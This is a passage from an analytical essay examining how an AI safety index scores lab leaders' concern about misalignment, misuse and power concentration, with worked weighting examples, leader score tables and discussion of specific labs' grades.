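| Anthropic | Among the most consistent in warning of extreme risks, though it has weakened its safety commitments as the warnings have sharpened | Nothing, though Amodei ranked seizures of power above lone attackers in an essay the institute quotes | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
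| Meta | Historically muted, with more emphasis on catastrophic risk since leaders changed in 2025 | Zuckerberg's 2024 worry about an "untrustworthy actor" with very strong AI | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | The company shares nothing about extreme risks, but Musk has a record of raising concerns | Nothing | D | F (0.65) |
| Mistral | Rarely mentions existential risk, and its leaders dismiss it | Mensch's fear of massive influence over how people think and vote | D- | F (0.33) |

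### How the indicator treats fear of concentrated power

The institute deserves credit for including "societal-scale disruption" in its definition, because a definition limited to extinction and mass death would exclude a leader who fears that a few companies will control what everyone reads. The institute also recorded Zuckerberg's and Mensch's fears in its notes, so a reviewer who thought those fears counted had the evidence.

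The institute's short company descriptions focus mostly on each company's views of existential risk. It describes Zuckerberg mainly as an opponent of existential-risk concerns and mentions his fear of concentrated power as a detail. It presents Mensch's fear as an argument he makes instead of accepting extreme risks, and its summary calls Mistral the company most dismissive of frontier AI risk. Reviewers don't grade individual indicators, so nobody outside the panel can tell whether Mensch got any credit for his warning.

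The broad wording also covers job loss, which the codebook keeps separate. The notes on Anthropic include Amodei's warning that AI may eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, and the notes on xAI include Musk's claim that AI and robots will replace all jobs. A leader who talked only about unemployment could therefore look as engaged with extreme risk as one who feared a pandemic.

A single measure can also make a change in which risk an executive fears most look like a loss of concern. The institute says Altman's public statements have become slightly more optimistic. The separate codes for which risks he fears show that his main worry also changed.

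A lab's domain grade cannot replace its score on the indicator. xAI and Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, both got a D for Information Sharing. Musk has warned about AI since 2014, but the institute found that Alibaba Cloud's leaders rarely discuss extreme risks. The other nine indicators, such as publishing a model's instructions and reporting incidents, evidently offset this difference.

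Elsewhere the institute says its Current Harms domain leaves out some real-world harms, including concentration of power, because they are hard to quantify or to blame on one company. That is a reasonable way to treat power concentration itself, but warnings about it are much easier to record. A coder can score them the same way as warnings about bioweapons.

Mistral objected to its grade on similar grounds. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the company argues that the index penalises open models, and that it is itself a risk for a handful of companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. It has a point about at least one indicator, which covers whether companies stop users from removing safeguards by training a model further, something a developer can hardly do after publishing the weights. But openness explains only part of Mistral's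 F, because the company could have published a safety framework and answered the institute's survey without closing its models, and it did neither.

### Equal totals, different fears

Suppose three invented leaders have the following concern levels, in the order misalignment, misuse, power concentration:

- A: 0, 1, 3
- B: 1, 3, 0
- C: 2, 1, 1

Labs A, B and C each total 4, so a single score would rate them as equally worried. But A mainly fears concentrated power, B fears misuse and C fears misalignment. A would probably publish model weights, which B would want to keep secret.

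Adding up the levels gives each risk the same weight. An index-maker who thinks one risk matters more can break the tie by giving that risk a larger weight. The table shows the result when one risk counts for half the score and the other two for a quarter each.

| Weights for misalignment, misuse, power concentration | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | All tied |
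| 50%, 25%, 25% | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 | C, B, A |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 1.25 | 1.75 | 1.25 | B, then A and C tied |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 1.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 | A, C, B |

Any of the three can come first, and the leaders don't have to say anything new for the order to change.

C's score is twice the misalignment weight, plus the misuse weight, plus the power concentration weight. A's score is the misuse weight plus three times the power concentration weight. The misuse weight cancels, so C's lead over A is 2 × (misalignment weight − power concentration weight). C outranks A exactly when the index-maker gives misalignment more weight than power concentration.

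The result therefore depends on which danger the index-maker thinks is worse. The leaders disagree about this, so an index-maker who ranks C above A is taking C's side.

### When one profile safely outranks another

Some comparisons don't depend on weights. One profile dominates another if it is at least as high on every risk and higher on at least one. A leader with levels of 2, 3 and 1 would dominate both B and C, but not A, who is higher on power concentration. The dominant profile scores higher under any set of positive weights because it is not lower on any risk. This holds even if the step from 0 to 1 differs in size from the step from 2 to 3, whereas unequal steps are a problem for any average.

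The next table applies this to eight real leaders, using each one's latest score from the past two years. A dash marks a blank. Wang's misuse score comes from the June letter on bioweapons. LeCun's 2 for power concentration is based on his November attack on Amodei and his January statement that "a handful of companies" in the US or China must not control AI assistants (CFA Institute, 2026).

| Leader | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration | Average without blanks |
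|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.33 |
| Altman | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Amodei | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hassabis | 2 | 2 | – | 2 |
| Wang | 2 | 2 | – | 2 |
| Mensch | 0 | – | 3 | 1.5 |
| LeCun | 0 | – | 2 | 1 |
| Musk | 1 | – | – | 1 |

LeCun and Musk have the same average, although LeCun calls an AI takeover science fiction and Musk thinks people will probably lose control of AI within ten years.

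Eight leaders make 28 pairs to compare. A blank could be any score from 0 to 3, so a coder should call a pair's ranking safe only if it holds for every possible score.

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| One leader ranks higher | Zuckerberg above Altman; Zuckerberg above Amodei |
| One leader ranks at least as high | Zuckerberg and Hassabis; Zuckerberg and Wang. Zuckerberg is higher unless the other also scores 3 for power concentration |
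| Tied | Altman and Amodei |
| No safe ranking, whatever the blanks hide | Mensch and Altman; Mensch and Amodei |
| Unknown because of blanks | The other 21: every pair with LeCun or Musk; Mensch with Zuckerberg, Hassabis or Wang; Hassabis or Wang with Altman or Amodei; Hassabis with Wang |

Mensch can't be ranked against Altman or Amodei because he scores lower than they do on misalignment and higher on power concentration. The same would be true of LeCun if a coder used his 3 from July 2025 instead of his latest 2. Most of the other comparisons fail only because information is missing. An interviewer could settle several of them by asking Hassabis whether he fears concentrated power and asking Musk and LeCun about attackers.

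Even the two clearest rankings are uncertain, because they depend on Zuckerberg's 3 for power concentration, which a careful coder could have made a 2, and on Altman's and Amodei's 2s, either of which could have been a 3. Zuckerberg's rank as the most concerned leader will also surprise readers who have heard him criticize talk of AI doom. It means only that he called two risks serious and a third the worst, on a four-level scale.

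#### Concern levels and the September slowdown debate

A leader's rank on concern also poorly predicts which policies he will support. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI*, reports how the leaders reacted in September to Amodei's plan for a coordinated slowdown. Musk, who shares the lowest average, backed the slowdown and wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis thought the direction correct, and Altman supported slower development. Zuckerberg, who has the highest average, rejected a coordinated slowdown.

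Zuckerberg's separate scores make his position easier to understand. Someone who fears concentrated power most may see an agreement among the leading labs as part of the danger. In July, according to Semafor, he argued that superintelligence shouldn't be "restricted to a few institutions". Linking that fear to his position is partly inference, because the reason he gave in September was that each lab already faces enough liability to make its own models safe. Microsoft's Nadella made the connection more openly. He welcomed deliberate pacing but said that "a handful of entities" must not control it.

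Musk's score of 1 for misalignment doesn't explain his support for a slowdown, and executives with identical profiles can favor different policies. Altman and Amodei score the same on all three risks, but Axios reports that Amodei wants a federal agency able to block a model's release from its first day, while Altman prefers an American-led international forum that certifies companies and countries.

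### What an average costs a forecast

Researchers may want to use leaders' fears to predict what their labs do. Suppose a leader's concern about misalignment correlates at 0.6 with the share of the lab's research staff who work on it. The figure is invented, because nobody seems to have measured it. Suppose also that fears of misuse and power concentration are linked to staffing only through fear of misalignment. Fear of misuse then predicts staffing only as far as it predicts fear of misalignment.

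Put every variable on a scale with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Call the fears M (misalignment), U (misuse) and P (power concentration), and call staffing S. Then

S = 0.6M + everything else that affects staffing,

where "everything else" is unrelated to any of the three fears. The single score is the average, T = (M + U + P) ÷ 3. The correlation between S and T is their covariance divided by the standard deviation of T, because the standard deviation of S is 1.

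If the three fears are unrelated to one another:

1. The covariance of S and T is 0.6 × (1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.2. The 1 is M's covariance with itself, and the zeros are its covariances with U and P.
2. The variance of T is (1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 9 = 1/3, so its standard deviation is 0.577.
3. The correlation is 0.2 ÷ 0.577 = 0.35.

If M and P correlate at −0.5, and U is unrelated to both:

1. The covariance is 0.6 × (1 + 0 − 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.1.
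2. The variance of T is (3 + 2 × (−0.5)) ÷ 9 = 2/9, so its standard deviation is 0.471.
3. The correlation is 0.1 ÷ 0.471 = 0.21.

In the first case, the two irrelevant fears add noise to the average. In the second, the average also loses some of the signal, because leaders who fear misalignment tend to score low on power concentration.

| Measure of concern | Correlation with staffing | Variation in staffing it accounts for | Labs needed to detect the link |
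|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment only | 0.60 | 36% | About 20 |
| Average of three unrelated fears | 0.35 | 12% | About 65 |
| Average, with M and P at −0.5 | 0.21 | 4.5% | About 175 |

The last column gives the number of labs a researcher would need for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant link at the usual 5% threshold. The index covers only nine companies, so even a measured correlation of 0.6 would be compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.9. Weakening the signal further would make a link harder to detect.

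The loss would be smaller if the fears were positively correlated. If each pair of fears correlated at 0.48, the average in the survey of American adults discussed above, the single score would still correlate with staffing at just under 0.5. But leaders may not resemble the public. LeCun's and Mensch's profiles suggest a negative correlation, while Zuckerberg's doesn't.

The average of an executive's scores on the three fears can also predict an outcome better than any single score. Suppose the outcome is a lab's total safety spending, including security against attackers and outside audits. If the three scores were uncorrelated with each other and each correlated with spending at 0.35, their average would correlate with it at about 0.6. A researcher should choose the outcome first, then use the fears that ought to affect it.

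### From a leader to a lab

Several people usually have influence over a lab, and at Google the coding depends on which person is chosen. The Future of Life Institute observes that Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks and that Google's don't. Hassabis has called AI deception "incredibly dangerous". Pichai told a 2025 summit in Paris that "the biggest risk could be missing out".

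Pichai's remark gets no score on any of the three risks because he names no harm that AI would do. His 2023 comment about losing control of AI is more than two years old, too old to count, so his current profile is blank. Giving Google Hassabis's scores would make the company look more worried than its chief executive has recently sounded. Averaging the two men's scores, with Pichai's blanks counted as zeros, would also mislead, because Google would get a 1 for misalignment, a level neither man has expressed. The two profiles should appear side by side, each with the person's job.

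The reviewers noticed the same gap between Hassabis's public messages and Google's political conduct, and called the company largely uncooperative on policy. For example, a trade association that Google belongs to opposed SB 315, an Illinois AI safety bill that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed.

Hassabis's scores have been a weaker guide to the lab since he stepped down in August. Nolan describes a major restructuring that followed model delays and several prominent departures. According to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026), Pichai said the changes would speed up work on artificial general intelligence. Hassabis remains chair, so his later remarks still matter, but a coder needs to start a new profile for Kavukcuoglu and leave it blank until he discusses the risks.

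#### Meta after LeCun

Meta's apparent concern about misalignment has risen since 2024, partly because Wang replaced LeCun. In 2024 LeCun scored 0 and Zuckerberg 1, an average of 0.5. Wang and Zuckerberg now score 2 each, which raises the average by 1.5. Replacing LeCun with Wang accounts for 1 point of that rise, and Zuckerberg's change of mind accounts for 0.5. Averages of concern levels are rough, but the split is worth reporting because hiring can change a company's average even if no executive changes their mind.

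After LeCun left Meta, the institute deleted his "complete B.S." remark from the company's notes. It also added a warning, which Wang co-wrote before he joined Meta, about rogue actors using superintelligence to make bioweapons and attack infrastructure. These changes make sense in a description of the current leaders' views, but less sense in an indicator of how openly a company communicates, since Meta had no part in Wang's earlier paper and employed LeCun when he made his remark. The codebook assigns each statement to the job its speaker held at the time. A coder describing the current leadership can add Wang's earlier views, marked as older than his job at Meta.

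People inside one lab also disagree. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) names Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, among the signatories, along with Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Zuckerberg was arguing against such talk at about the same time. A coder who used Zhao's signature to describe Meta's position would get the company's stance on a slowdown backwards.

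How much a leader's fears matter depends on who can overrule him. OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, according to the institute, so Altman's views probably carry a lot of weight there. The institute couldn't establish which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of the executives. Amodei has objected to this kind of arrangement. *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports his view that a small group of AI leaders, including himself, should not be in charge of the technology's future.

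#### Musk's warnings and xAI's grade

xAI shows most clearly that a leader's concern is different from his company's conduct. On 3 June, when the institute stopped collecting evidence, Musk's latest score for misalignment was the 2 from his April testimony, the same as Amodei's. Anthropic got the highest overall grade and xAI got an F, having fallen from fourth place to seventh since the winter edition.

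The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure that connects dangerous test results to decisions about releasing a model. They also cited reports that people had used xAI's Grok model to make sexual images of minors. Musk personally supported SB 1047, a California safety bill, in 2024, but xAI has taken no public position on the three later state bills that the institute tracks. The reviewers described a gap between Musk's communications and xAI's.

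There is reason for some caution about xAI's F. The company scored 0.65, just under the 0.7 cutoff. It also didn't complete the institute's survey this time, and the institute concedes that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice. xAI's grade may be low partly because outsiders can't see some of its work, though a lab with a strong safety team would have good reason to mention it.

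At other labs, grades match leaders' concern about misalignment more closely. The three companies with the highest grades had leaders who score 2, and Mistral, whose chief executive scores 0, came last. But six Western labs are too few to establish a pattern, and companies earn some credit on the index for talking about catastrophic risk, so the two measures aren't fully independent.

### What a single score is good for

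A single grade lets readers compare nine companies at a glance and follow them over time. Without reading a hundred pages of notes, they can see that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. A single grade is also hard to ignore. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. More than half of them completed it this time, after showing little interest at first. He has an obvious reason to say so, but companies do seem to care how they rank.

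A company with a profile of three scores, rather than a single score, can advertise the best one and stay quiet about the others, and a busy legislator may never look further.

Index-makers can keep the single score without misleading readers if they also publish the profile, the weights, and how the ranks change when the weights do. For the invented leaders, they could report the change in ranks in one line. If every possible set of weights is equally likely, A comes first in 37% of them, B in 36% and C in 28%. Readers would see that the order depends almost entirely on the weights.

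The Future of Life Institute already publishes a grade for each domain and says that it averages them, so readers can try other weights. Anthropic's letter grades are at least as high as every other company's in all six domains. It could lose first place only if Risk Assessment, where OpenAI is slightly ahead within the same letter grade, counted for nearly the whole total. This makes the ranking at the top look more reliable. Meta's lead over the Chinese company Z.ai is less secure. Z.ai has a better grade for Current Harms and would overtake Meta if that domain counted for roughly half of the total.

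Readers can't reweight the indicators within a domain, because reviewers choose their own weights there and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Confidentiality probably helps reviewers to be frank. But Axios notes that the panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI, so their weights may well favour misalignment over concentrated power. The institute could ask reviewers to grade each indicator and publish only the panel's averages. It should also print the numerical score next to the letter grade, because OpenAI's 2.28 appears as a C in the index's scorecard and as a C+ in its discussion of the results.

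An index-maker or journalist with room for only one number should name the risk the number measures. "Misalignment concern: 0 out of 3" is accurate for Mensch without implying that he has no worries about AI.
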